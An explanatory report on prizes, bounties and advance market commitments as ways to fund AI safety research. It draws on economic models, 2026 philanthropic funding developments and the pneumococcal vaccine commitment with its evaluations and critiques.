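# Prizes and Advance Market Commitments as Funding for AI Safety

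## Paying for effort and paying for results

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Governments, philanthropists and AI companies pay for most of it in advance, through grants and salaries. Economists call this push funding, which researchers receive before or during the work, whether or not it succeeds. With pull funding, a funder promises money in advance and pays it only when someone delivers a stated result. Parents who pay a tutor by the hour are using push funding, and any bonus they promise the tutor if their child passes the exam is pull funding.

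An interviewee in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* points out that the ordinary commercial market is the most familiar form of pull funding. Many people will pay a company for a better car battery, but nobody pays it for trying to invent one. Prizes, bounties and purchase commitments are meant to create a similar reward where the market offers too little.

### Prizes, bounties and purchase commitments

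An inducement prize is a reward that a funder announces in advance for whoever first or best meets stated criteria. For example, a town might offer $5,000 for the best design for a new playground. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute prizes, which pay for reaching a fixed target, from relative prizes, which pay for beating the other entrants. A prize for the first person to run a mile in under four minutes is absolute, while a prize for winning a race is relative because it is awarded whatever the winner's time.

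A retroactive prize rewards work already done, partly so that others will expect such rewards in future. A school might give an award to a pupil who started a homework club without being asked, hoping that other pupils will notice. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed the evidence on prizes, makes a similar distinction between inducement prizes and "recognition prizes".

A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each instance of a defined result. A publisher that pays readers two dollars for every misprint they report is offering a bounty, and software companies pay people who report security flaws in the same way.

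An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a future product that meets a specification, from any qualifying supplier. For example, the residents of a village without a bakery might sign a contract to buy 300 loaves a week at a fixed price from any baker who opens there and whose bread passes an agreed test. The specification consists of the written requirements for the bread and the test. Under an ordinary procurement contract, the villagers would instead choose a particular baker at the outset.

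### Why markets supply too little safety research

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. Researchers try to develop training methods that give a system the intended aims, tests that expose dangerous behaviour before release, and ways to keep a system under human control if its aims turn out wrong.

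Most of the benefit of AI safety work goes to people who never pay for it. A developer that prevents a disaster protects the whole public but can charge only its customers. Ideas are also easy to copy, so once a team publishes a better training method, every rival can use it for free. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that promotes pull funding, lists both problems among the common reasons markets undersupply innovation. It adds that a few large buyers can bargain the price down until it no longer covers the cost of invention, which economists call hold-up. Its example is the COVID-19 vaccine. The capacity to make three billion courses a year was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, but buyers paid $6 to $40.

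AI companies have their own reasons to pay for some of this, since customers want systems that follow instructions. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes heavy spending inside the company but concedes that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. OpenAI therefore gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a grant programme that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set up in 2025. The programme has £27 million in funding and has chosen its first 60 grant recipients. These grants are push funding, which is typical of the field.

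### When pull is the better choice

Clancy and colleagues reduce the choice of mechanism to three questions: whether the funder can state the problem, whether it can specify verifiable criteria for a solution, and whether it can identify the people most able to deliver one. The table lists the mechanisms that, in their framework, make the fullest use of the funder's knowledge in each case.

| Can state the problem | Can specify a solution | Can identify the team | Mechanisms favoured |
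|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | No | Building up a research field; tax credits for research |
| No | – | Yes | Grants to a researcher for a broad agenda; in-house science |
| Yes | No | No | Relative prize |
| Yes | No | Yes | Research contracts; actively managed research programmes; joint ventures |
| Yes | Yes | No | Absolute prize; milestone payments; AMC; subsidy per unit sold |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Procurement contract; grant for a specific project; loans |

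Absolute prizes and AMCs are the better choice when the funder knows what it wants but not who can deliver it. A funder that knows both may as well hire the best team directly, so that others don't spend effort competing. A funder that can describe the problem but not the solution can't set a target for payment, and the authors give AI safety as an example. They acknowledge that how much a funder knows is a matter of degree, and a funder may be able to specify a solution to one part of a problem but not to the rest.

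American biofuel policy shows how much the second answer can depend on the state of the technology. A 2007 law required fuel suppliers to blend in rising volumes of two kinds of ethanol, which guaranteed demand for both. Producers already knew how to make ethanol from corn, so the guarantee led them to build factories, and output met the statutory volumes through 2022. Making ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still required scientific advances. Those did not come on schedule despite the guarantee, and production fell so far short that the government repeatedly cut the targets.

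Pull funding has a further advantage when applicants know more about their chances than the funder does. Sayed and Snyder (2026), in *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, a preliminary draft, work out the consequences in a simple model. Each firm has a cost *c* of attempting the project and a probability *p* of succeeding, and only the firm knows these numbers. The funder offers a payment *R* to every firm that tries and an additional payment *x* to a firm that succeeds. A firm enters if

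*R* + *px* ≥ *c*.

Suppose two teams would each spend $1 million, one with a 50 per cent chance of success and the other with 5 per cent. A $1 million grant attracts both, because it covers their costs whether or not they succeed. The funder spends $2 million and has a 52.5 per cent chance that at least one team succeeds, if their outcomes are independent. If the funder instead offers a $3 million prize and no grant, the strong team enters because it would win $1.5 million on average, while the weak team does not enter because it would win only $150,000 on average. The funder then has a 50 per cent chance of success at an average cost of $1.5 million, without having to work out which team is stronger.

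The strong team, though, expects $1.5 million for work that costs it $1 million. Under pull funding, firms can profit from both low costs and high chances of success, which raises the funder's bill. Sayed and Snyder prove that, outside boundary cases, the cheapest offer always contains some pull and often some push. If the funder must choose one, pure pull is cheaper when there are many firms or when a modest chance of success is enough. Pure push is cheaper when there are few firms or the funder needs success to be very likely, because every firm will accept a large enough grant, but a firm that rates its chances near zero won't pursue even an enormous prize. Alignment has few experienced teams and success matters a great deal, so the model supports prizes less strongly there than its headline result suggests. The model also assumes that the funder knows in advance exactly which innovation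 it wants.

Finally, a solution should be easier to check than to find. A mathematical proof can take years to discover, but a computer can check a formal version quickly. By contrast, almost anyone can produce a policy idea, and deciding whether it is good may take longer than writing it, so a prize for policy ideas saves the funder little work.

### What pull funding costs

Competing teams duplicate one another's work. They also have reason to keep early results, useful tools and failed approaches to themselves. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, considers this a serious drawback wherever sharing would speed everyone up. More entrants do not always mean more independent chances of success. Clancy and colleagues point out that entrants who all rely on the same false scientific assumption will fail together, and an open contest gives the funder no way to steer some of them toward other approaches.

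Entrants must also finance their own work until the prize is paid. Suppose a team spends $1 million now, pays 15 per cent a year for its capital and expects the prize in five years. To break even, it needs a prize of about $2 million if it is certain to win, or about $8 million if it has a one in four chance. A government that borrowed at 4 per cent to fund the same work up front would owe about $1.2 million after five years. Teams without backers willing to wait stay out, and they may be the ones with the best ideas. Milestone payments, which reward stages of progress, reduce the financing burden. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share those results, which would also reduce duplication.

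Entrants work towards whatever triggers payment, so a badly chosen criterion directs their effort to the wrong thing. Clancy and colleagues contrast two ways of asking for help against pandemics. "Improve pandemic preparedness" is good enough for a grant programme, but as a condition of payment it would let almost anything qualify, or let the funder refuse to pay at all. A firm can be sure it has made a vaccine at least 75 per cent effective against two genera of coronavirus. But that criterion is narrower, and it gives the firm no reason to work on any other part of preparedness.

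### Why the idea revived in 2026

These arguments are much older than the current interest in them, but the amount of money in prospect grew in 2026. Early in the year Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was worth $380 billion, and its seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued that pledge at $37.8 billion. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

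Little of this money can be spent yet. Anthropic describes the pledges in its stock-market filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell. Employees have pledged perhaps $23 billion in shares, which the company will match at up to three to one, but many of them cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into its own fund, with no timetable for spending them. The founders have not settled on recipients, so nobody knows how much will reach AI safety. For pull funding, the revocability matters more than the delay, because a firm will not spend years working towards a prize that the donor can withdraw. A donor who wants to offer a prize therefore has to make a binding commitment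 first.

Few people make AI safety grants for a living. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in May that a new recruit at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without the recruit the money would usually go unspent for another year. One sceptical reader calculated from a figure of about 50 full-time grantmakers worldwide that each had some 28 people in the field to look after, and thought that manageable. Muehlhauser told another sceptic that new staff would spend much of their time identifying gaps and finding founders for organisations that do not yet exist.

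By June the shortage had become an argument for pull funding. The argument is that grantmakers have to find, assess and choose every recipient, so a funder with ten times the money needs roughly ten times the staff. With pull funding, the funder defines a result and a price once, anyone in the world may try to achieve the result, and a larger purse takes hardly more work to offer than a small one. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, another 2026 essay, complains that the subject had received practically no discussion.

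Pull funding takes more labour than the argument implies. Someone has to write the specification, attract entrants and judge what they deliver, and in AI safety this work needs much the same experts who now assess grants. Even the Center for Global Development, which would like to see far more AMCs, says they are rare partly because they take time to design and there is a lack of institutions able to run them. Grantmakers can also speed up. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, after simplifying its approvals. It still names staff time as the funder's main constraint.

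Delaney's case for prizes, published in July, rests more on timing than on staffing. If a donor's investments are growing fast, paying later is cheaper than paying now, and Delaney thinks this alone could more than double what the money achieves. By then, more capable AI systems may help judge the entries. Independent judges and clear criteria would also reassure researchers who hesitate to take money from employees of AI companies. Delaney is more hopeful about prizes for hardware that verifies how data centres use their chips than about prizes for alignment.

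A donor saves money by waiting to pay, but entrants must finance their work over the same years at a higher cost of capital. Coefficient Giving instead sees the expected increase in funding as a reason to give sooner, because organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. A credible prize can change what people work on long before anyone collects it, provided those people can raise money against the prospect of winning. University groups and small nonprofits do much of the independent work on alignment, and most of them cannot raise money this way.

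### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026. Resolution is led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving and pursues alignment through theory and rigorous experiment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported the grant in the second week of July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. It has a $108 million base and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs".

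Almost a third of the money is therefore conditional, but all of it is push funding, because researchers and computing power are inputs. The condition protects Coefficient Giving from paying for capacity that Resolution cannot use, which is sensible with an organisation a few weeks old, but Resolution can meet it without discovering anything. Resolution describes its research as a set of bets "all of which could fail". If it hires well, needs the computers and every bet fails, it can still collect the full $160 million without breaking any term it has made public. Under a prize or an AMC, the same honest failure would earn nothing. Coefficient Giving could state the problem and had found a team it trusted, but it had no finished solution to specify. Clancy and colleagues recommend push funding for a funder in that position.

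## How an advance market commitment changes a firm's investment

An advance market commitment suits a funder that, unlike Coefficient Giving, can specify the product but does not know who should make it. Economists developed the theory for vaccines against diseases common in poor countries, where aid agencies are often the main buyers. It applies to any product that needs a large investment before the first sale.

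### Hold-up

Suppose a firm can build a vaccine factory for $500 million and then make each dose for $1. It will build only if it expects a price far enough above $1 to recover the cost of the factory. Once the factory is built, refusing to sell won't recover that money, so the firm would rather sell at $1.10 than not sell. An aid agency that negotiates at that point can push the price down towards $1. It may have meant to pay more, but every dollar it saves can buy health care for someone else, and campaigners press it to bargain hard. The firm expects this, so it builds a small factory or none, even if the vaccine would be worth far more than it costs.

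*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020; published in *Management Science* in 2022) gave the first formal analysis of how an AMC deals with this problem. In the model, a donor buys from a single firm on behalf of a poor country. The donor announces any commitment before the firm builds its factory. Once the factory is built, the two bargain over price and quantity and divide the gains from trade. The table defines the main symbols and gives invented figures for an example.

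| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | Doses the factory can make each year | The firm chooses |
| *P*(*Q*) | What one more dose is worth to the donor | $5, less 2.5 cents for every million doses already supplied |
| *c* | Cost of making a dose once the factory exists | $1 |
| *κ* | Yearly cost of financing the capacity to make one dose a year | $1 |
| *β* | The firm's share of the gains from trade | One third |
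| *r* | Interest rate | 5 per cent |
| *F* | Size of the donor's fund | The donor chooses |

If the donor owned the factory, it would add capacity until the last dose was worth exactly what it cost, including its share of the factory:

*P*(*Q*) = *c* + *κ*.

In the example the right-hand side is $2, so the donor would build for 120 million doses a year. An independent firm pays the whole cost of the capacity but receives only the share *β* of what it earns. It stops building where

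*P*(*Q*) = *c* + *κ*/*β*,

which is $4 in the example, or 40 million doses a year. Take a dose that is worth $3.50 to the donor. It costs $2 in all, so it is worth making. But once the factory exists, the two sides are dividing $2.50, the value of the dose less the $1 it costs to produce, and the firm's third is 83 cents. That does not cover the $1 it spent on capacity. A firm with all the bargaining power would build for the full 120 million doses, and a firm with almost none would build nothing.

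### The promise and the price cap

The Center for Global Development's original AMC proposal used the example of a guaranteed price of $15 per treatment for the first 200 million treatments. The buying country would pay $1 and the sponsors $14. A firm could then plan on revenue of up to $3 billion if its vaccine met the specification and countries wanted it.

In return, the firm would agree to sell further doses at close to marginal cost, the cost of making one more dose. A firm with a patent would normally charge much more to recover its research spending. High prices exclude people who could have paid the production cost, and a government that fears a later price rise may not adopt the vaccine at all. Under an AMC, the firm recovers its investment from the early, subsidised doses, so the later price only has to cover the cost of production.

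Kremer and colleagues find that the price cap also removes a sole supplier's incentive to keep its factory small. Without a cap, the supplier can gain from a small factory because scarce doses are worth more to the donor and so sell for more. In the example, a cap of $2 a dose, combined with a suitable lump sum paid at the start, would lead the firm to build enough capacity for all 120 million doses. The firm must also be required to supply doses, since otherwise it could refuse to sell until the donor agreed to drop the cap.

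### Why a subsidy per dose can fail

The obvious way to pay out the fund is a fixed subsidy on each dose until the money runs out. A $1.5 billion fund that pays $3.50 on top of the price of each dose, roughly what the first AMC offered for a pneumococcal vaccine, would subsidize about 429 million doses. A sole supplier that makes 30 million doses a year would collect the whole fund in about 14 years. If it built a factory twice as large, it would collect the same $1.5 billion in about 7 years.

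At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the payments are worth about $1.26 billion today if they are spread over 7 years and about $1.07 billion if they are spread over 14. By doubling its factory to get the money sooner, the firm would therefore gain about $190 million in subsidy, which may be much less than the extra capacity costs. If the unspent money stays in the fund and earns 5 per cent interest, the firm gains nothing from being paid sooner, because the money grows as fast in the fund as it would in the firm's own account.

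In the model, such a subsidy raises the firm's profit by *βF* whatever the size of its factory. The firm keeps only a share of the fund because the donor, knowing about the subsidy, bargains harder over the rest of the price. The firm in the example still builds capacity for 40 million doses, so the donor's spending adds no capacity. Kremer and colleagues get the same result with several suppliers, but this depends on their assumption that the firms and the donor bargain together over how to share the fund. If the firms raced to sell instead, the one with the larger factory would collect more of the fund, so each would have a reason to build more capacity.

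The three economists had met the problem in practice as members of the Economic Expert Group, which advised the donors on the pneumococcal AMC. The group's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2008) warned that the original design could use up the $1.5 billion and still leave as much as two-thirds of demand unmet. Manufacturers were afraid of building capacity for orders that might never come, and they could earn more by selling to rich countries. A supply clause added to the problem. After the fund ran out, each firm would have to keep supplying, at a low price, about as many doses a year as it had sold in its best subsidised year, which gave firms a reason to keep their sales down from the start.

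### Tying the fund to capacity

The Economic Expert Group proposed giving each firm a share of the fund in proportion to the yearly supply it promised. If the target is 200 million doses a year, a firm that commits to 30 million can collect 15 per cent of the $1.5 billion, or $225 million, and a firm that commits to 60 million can collect $450 million. Under this rule, a firm that doubles its factory doubles its subsidy. The payment per dose matters less than before, because it determines only how fast the firm draws its share.

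In the model, the firm now builds until

*P*(*Q*) + *rF*/*q̂* = *c* + *κ*/*β*,

where *q̂* is the donor's target for yearly supply. The added term is the yearly value of the fund for each dose of capacity. In the example, the donor does best with a target of 90 million doses and a fund of $2.25 billion, which adds $1.25 to the firm's side of the calculation. The donor could get all 120 million doses this way, but it would have to pay a higher rate on the whole factory, and the fund would need to be $4.8 billion.

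An all-or-nothing contract does better because it pays the subsidy only if the firm supplies the full 120 million doses, so a firm that builds a small factory gets none of it. The donor then needs to offer only enough to leave the firm as well off as it would be without a deal, which is $1.6 billion in the example. Kremer and colleagues prove that no other contract the firm would accept is better for the donor. They note that the US government's 2020 agreement with Pfizer, worth about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, resembled this design.

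| Arrangement in the example | Doses a year | Fund |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 40 million | None |
| Subsidy per dose until the fund runs out | 40 million | Any size |
| Share of the fund tied to promised supply | 90 million | $2.25 billion |
| Subsidy only for the full quantity | 120 million | $1.6 billion |

But the donor has to know the firm's costs to write the all-or-nothing contract. The expert group interviewed manufacturers and hired consultants, but could not narrow the range of plausible production costs much. If the donor offers enough to attract a high-cost firm, a low-cost firm may keep the difference as profit, and critics who later learn the true costs will call it a giveaway. The donor can reduce this profit by buying fewer doses when the firm reports high costs, but then fewer children get the vaccine. Paying directly for the factory is also risky, because the firm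 could build a poor one and abandon it, or use it to make something else.

### Close and distant targets

The pneumococcal vaccine was a technologically close target, since versions suited to poor countries were already in late trials. AMCs were originally meant for distant targets, such as a malaria vaccine, which nobody had yet invented. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) argue in *Advance Market Commitments* that the funder lacks different information in the two cases. With a close target, the funder can learn from published trials whether the product works, but only the firm knows what it costs to make. With a distant target, researchers know more than the funder about their chances of success, but nobody yet knows the production cost, so no firm can profit from concealing it. In the formal model, this can make a distant target cheaper for the funder than a close one, even though the funder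 must also pay for the research.

In the model, a firm can build a factory of any size, but it either does the research or doesn't, so its decision to do the research depends on the total reward. The subsidy per dose can therefore still get a vaccine invented, even though it failed to enlarge the factory. Suppose the research costs $500 million and is certain to succeed. Without a commitment, the firm in the example expects a profit of $133 million from selling the vaccine, before subtracting the cost of research, so it does not start. It will start if its third of the fund covers the missing $367 million, which requires a fund of $1.1 billion. If the research has an even chance of success, the fund must be $2.6 billion. In both cases the firm still builds capacity for only 40 million doses, unless the donor adds a condition about capacity.

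A harder problem with distant targets is writing the specification. Years before a product exists, nobody can foresee all the ways it might pass the agreed tests and still be of little use. It might be too awkward to administer, for example, or have side effects that parents won't accept. Kremer and colleagues model this as the firm's choice between spending money on real research and offering a useless product that meets the written terms. The donor has a reason to approve the useless product, because its money is locked in the fund and it can recover some only by approving the sale and bargaining for a share. The firm can then collect *βF* without doing the research, so the fund gives it no incentive to do any.

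The solution is to make the country pay a small part of the price. A government will not spend even a few cents on a useless vaccine, and without the government's payment the fund pays nothing. This co-payment, called a "kill switch", also protects the donor if circumstances change. If genetic modification wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, countries would stop wanting even an excellent malaria vaccine, and the donor would not have to pay for one. The co-payment tests a product's value only when buyers will use the product and are spending their own money, and it is not obvious that AI safety has such buyers.

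Distant targets also make it more expensive to pay several suppliers. The donors behind the pneumococcal AMC wanted more than one manufacturer, to lower prices and protect against supply interruptions. Suppose a firm needs the prospect of $2 billion to attempt an invention. If the donor reserves half the fund for later entrants, it has to offer $4 billion to give the first inventor the same incentive. The original proposal instead concentrated the reward on one supplier and relied on the price cap to keep the vaccine affordable. The donor could add penalties for failing to deliver, and could launch a new AMC if it later wanted a better vaccine. But a contract that controls one firm's price and supply for many years is hard to write and enforce, which is the main argument for paying several.

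Politics tends to favour close targets even where a distant one would bring larger benefits. A firm with an almost finished product has more reason to lobby than a firm with an early idea, and it may try to have the specification written to exclude its rivals' products. Politicians also prefer results that arrive while they are still in office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching a bundle of AMCs that includes both close and distant targets.

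### The cost of offering too little

If a donor offers too little, it may get no vaccine, which can be a greater loss than the money wasted by offering too much. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal programme's price of $3.50 a dose with a hypothetical $2. They estimate that each dose gives an average of 0.063 years of healthy life, or about 23 days. Spending the $1.50 saved at the lower price on another health programme, at $1,638 per healthy year, would give about eight hours. On these figures, the lower price is a mistake if it carries more than a 1.5 per cent risk that the manufacturers refuse to take part.

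The answer depends heavily on what else the money could buy. If another programme could provide a healthy year for $150, the donor could accept a 25 per cent risk of refusal and still prefer the lower price. The authors also helped to design the programme whose price they are defending. Their general point holds despite both caveats, because a donor has little to gain from haggling over a vaccine worth many times its price. The same reasoning applies to co-payments. With the $1,638 alternative, abolishing a 20-cent co-payment would be worthwhile if it raised vaccinations by just 0.2 per cent. For a close target, where trials have already shown that the vaccine works, the donor loses little by giving up the market test.

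### What makes the promise credible

Once the firm has invested, the donor would save money by backing out of its promise. A firm that thinks there is an even chance of this will treat a $1 billion fund as if it were worth $500 million. A binding contract helps because the firm can sue.

In the model, the donor must also be unable to use the money for anything else. Usually a third party holds the money in escrow and may release it only for the stated purpose. If the donor could take back unspent money, it would demand a lower price to make up for the subsidy payments it could otherwise have kept. Kremer and colleagues show that the same thing happens if the donor receives only the interest, since the right to collect interest forever is worth as much as the fund. Paying the interest to an outside party works better, because the donor and the firm then both lose by leaving money in the fund,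 and a larger factory lets them get it out faster.

Somebody must also decide whether a product meets the specification. A donor that made this decision itself could avoid paying by reading the terms very strictly, so the Center for Global Development proposed an independent adjudication committee. But an adjudicator can only apply the terms as written, so a distant target also needs the market test.

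Even a binding promise may leave the firm with a large risk. *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation by the consultancy Dalberg, judged the programme's guarantees relatively weak in financial terms, although the pledges were legally binding. The firms would be paid only if countries ordered the vaccine and Gavi, the alliance that bought it for them, could raise more money to cover the basic price. Three of the four manufacturers Dalberg interviewed agreed that binding pledges were essential, but all three wanted firmer commitments in future, such as guaranteed purchases.

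The Economic Expert Group had considered guarantees of this kind, such as a donor committing to buy half of the forecast demand in the first year, with the proportion falling to a tenth by the fifth. Some doses might go unused, but the group argued that wasting a dose does society much less harm than leaving a child unvaccinated. However, the donor pays for the guaranteed doses whether or not any country wants them. The main risk with a nearly finished vaccine is buying too many doses, but if the product hasn't been invented yet, the donor might have to buy something useless because it meets every written requirement.

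## What purchase commitments have achieved in vaccines and carbon removal

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for the first advance market commitment, which was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated that it was killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it covered the strains common in rich countries, where it cost more than $70 a dose, according to IP-Watch's *GAVI, Gates Deploy Industry-Favoured Incentive for Vaccines to Poor Countries* (2009).

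### How the pneumococcal programme worked

Italy gave $635 million and the United Kingdom $485 million, about three-quarters of the fund between them. Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation gave the rest. The World Bank held the money, and Gavi launched the programme in June 2009 for 73 countries.

The specification listed minimum requirements, including which strains a vaccine had to cover and how the firm had to package it. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine qualified. It had little to investigate, because WHO had already reviewed the vaccines for quality and safety. The committee accepted Pfizer's vaccine in August 2010, one day after WHO approved it.

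To draw on the fund, a firm had to sign a ten-year contract to supply a certain number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each. The programme divided the fund in proportion to each firm's share of the 200 million doses a year that Gavi expected countries to need, as the Economic Expert Group had proposed. In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million.

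The firm receives this money as a top-up of $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of its doses, according to Gavi's *How it works*, so it earns $7 on each of those doses. A share of $225 million covers about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply. After that, the firm must keep selling at $3.50 or less until the contract ends. The top-up averages 75 cents a dose over all 300 million doses. The total price stays at $7 while the subsidy lasts, so a firm that charges less than $3.50 gets a larger top-up on each dose and uses up its share sooner. UNICEF's *PCV vaccine prices* (2024) lists top-ups of as much as $5.

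Gavi issued four rounds of contracts between 2010 and 2018, and a fifth in 2020 added the Serum Institute of India. The table shows what each firm promised in total.

| Firm | Doses promised a year | Share of 200 million | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 93 million | 46.5% | $697.5 million |
| GSK | 72 million | 36% | $540 million |
| Serum Institute of India | 10 million | 5% | $75 million |
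| Not allocated | 25 million | 12.5% | $187.5 million |

Donors moved unused money to a similar fund for COVID-19 vaccines, according to Devex's *Gavi launches tool to ensure equitable access to coronavirus vaccine*.

The AMC's $1.5 billion covered a small part of what the vaccines cost. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* shows that Gavi spent $448 million on the vaccines in 2019, with $74 million coming from the AMC and the rest from Gavi's general budget. The firms were therefore relying on an existing large buyer.

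### Children vaccinated and deaths averted

Purchases rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 164 million in 2016, and by the end of 2019 the vaccine was in use in 60 of the 73 countries. The share of children there who received all three doses rose from 1 per cent in 2010 to 48 per cent in 2018.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder's 2020 review reports that the vaccines immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Gavi's own count was 184 million children by the end of 2018, and its annual report gives the 700,000 as a projection of the future deaths that vaccination would avert by 2020. An earlier estimate, in Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation summary*, was 230,000 to 290,000 deaths averted through 2015. All these figures come from models and describe the effect of the vaccine, which some of the children would have received without an AMC.

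Pneumococcal vaccine coverage has continued to rise. In the 57 countries that Gavi now supports, it rose from 56 per cent in 2019 to 75 per cent in 2024 (Gavi, 2026). Secure PCV's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) gives a world figure of 67 per cent for 2024, and Secure PCV's *Historic Milestone* gives 71 per cent for 2025.

### How much of this the commitment caused

Kremer and colleagues estimated the effect of the AMC by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought both vaccines for poor countries over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world rate almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did, and shortages of the pneumococcal vaccine were less severe.

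They then calculated how many fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had caught up as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine. For each year after introduction, the shortfall is

(*P*<sub>g</sub>/*P*<sub>w</sub> − *R*<sub>g</sub>/*R*<sub>w</sub>) × *P*<sub>w</sub> × *N*,

where *P* is pneumococcal coverage and *R* is rotavirus coverage, g stands for Gavi's countries and w for the world, and *N* is the number of infants in Gavi's countries. Suppose that 40 per cent of the world's infants get the pneumococcal vaccine, and that Gavi's countries have reached 80 per cent of the world rate for that vaccine but only 50 per cent for rotavirus. With 80 million infants, the shortfall for that year is 0.3 × 0.4 × 80 million, or 9.6 million children. Adding up the actual figures for nine years gives 67 million children. At three doses each and 0.063 years of healthy life per dose,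 they would have lost more than 12 million years of healthy life.

This calculation attributes the whole difference between the two vaccines to the AMC. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the programme, acknowledge that they have no good evidence of what would have happened without it. Nobody knows when firms would have finished the vaccines, what they would have charged or how much donors would have spent in other ways.

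Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, which summarises a 2015 study by Boston Consulting Group, concludes that the results cannot be credited to the AMC alone, for three reasons. Pneumococcus kills a great many children, so governments may have wanted the pneumococcal vaccine more than others. WHO had strongly recommended it before the AMC began, and other programmes were helping countries introduce it.

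The pneumococcal vaccine's five-year advantage over the rotavirus vaccine also depends on the starting dates. Kremer and colleagues count from 2008 for the pneumococcal vaccine and from 2006 for rotavirus. If they had counted from 2000, when the first pneumococcal vaccine went on sale, the pneumococcal catch-up time would have been longer than the rotavirus one. Starting from 2008 is defensible because the first vaccine was poorly suited to developing countries.

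*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Reinstein, 2023) introduces three signed reviews of the paper for The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research. Joel Tan, one of the reviewers, tested whether the result depended on using rotavirus as the comparison vaccine and found that coverage of the alternatives had grown even more slowly. A spreadsheet titled *Counterfactual Impact of the Pneumococcal Vaccine Advanced Market Commitment* puts average coverage in Gavi's countries over 12 years at 49 per cent for pneumococcus, 12 per cent for rotavirus, 9 per cent for yellow fever and 2 per cent for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. Comparing pneumococcus with a weighted average of the other three implies an effect of 38 percentage points, against 37 with rotavirus alone.

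Adding comparison vaccines does not solve the main problem, because none of them was for a disease that kills as many children as pneumococcal disease. HPV vaccine also goes to older girls, whom routine childhood clinics do not reach. Tan suspected that the health gains were somewhat overstated, since the burden of pneumococcal disease had been falling in poor countries for two decades before the AMC. Another reviewer, Dan Tortorice, asked for more estimates using different counterfactuals, and the authors agreed that readers should interpret their figures cautiously.

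Kremer and colleagues argue that because the vaccine is so cost-effective, the programme was worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of speeding up vaccination. If the AMC caused the whole gap with rotavirus, the $1.5 billion fund bought 12 million years of healthy life at about $125 per year, plus about $56 per year for the ordinary price of the doses. If it caused a tenth of the gap, the total is about $1,300 per year, still below the $1,638 limit for "highly cost-effective" in these countries under WHO's standard. If it caused only a fiftieth, the total is more than $6,000, and the donors could have done more good by spending the money elsewhere.

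### Price, shortages and late adoption

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argues that the programme overpaid. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that the designers set the price without good information on what the vaccines cost to make. Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the fund and reduced their prices by only about 15 per cent in a decade. The Serum Institute agreed in 2020 to supply its vaccine for $2 a dose, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020), and has since cut the price to $1.55.

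Kremer and colleagues reply that the production cost is the wrong comparison, because a firm also has to pay for its factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same low price. Lower-income countries in the Americas, outside the programme, were paying $12 or more a dose, and the US government was paying $137. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two firms would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both stayed in the programme as prices fell. The Serum Institute's price is weaker evidence of overpayment than it looks, because its vaccine arrived ten years later, was somewhat cheaper to make and had received substantial push funding.

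The commitment increased supply, but not by enough at first. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed introduction in 23 countries. An estimated 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine as a result. Pfizer and GSK had built little more capacity than their contracts required, and Gavi had based those contracts on forecasts that turned out too low. Its first tender was for 60 million doses a year, although the programme's target was 200 million. Tying the fund to promised capacity encourages firms to build what they promise, but the buyer still has to contract for the right number of doses.

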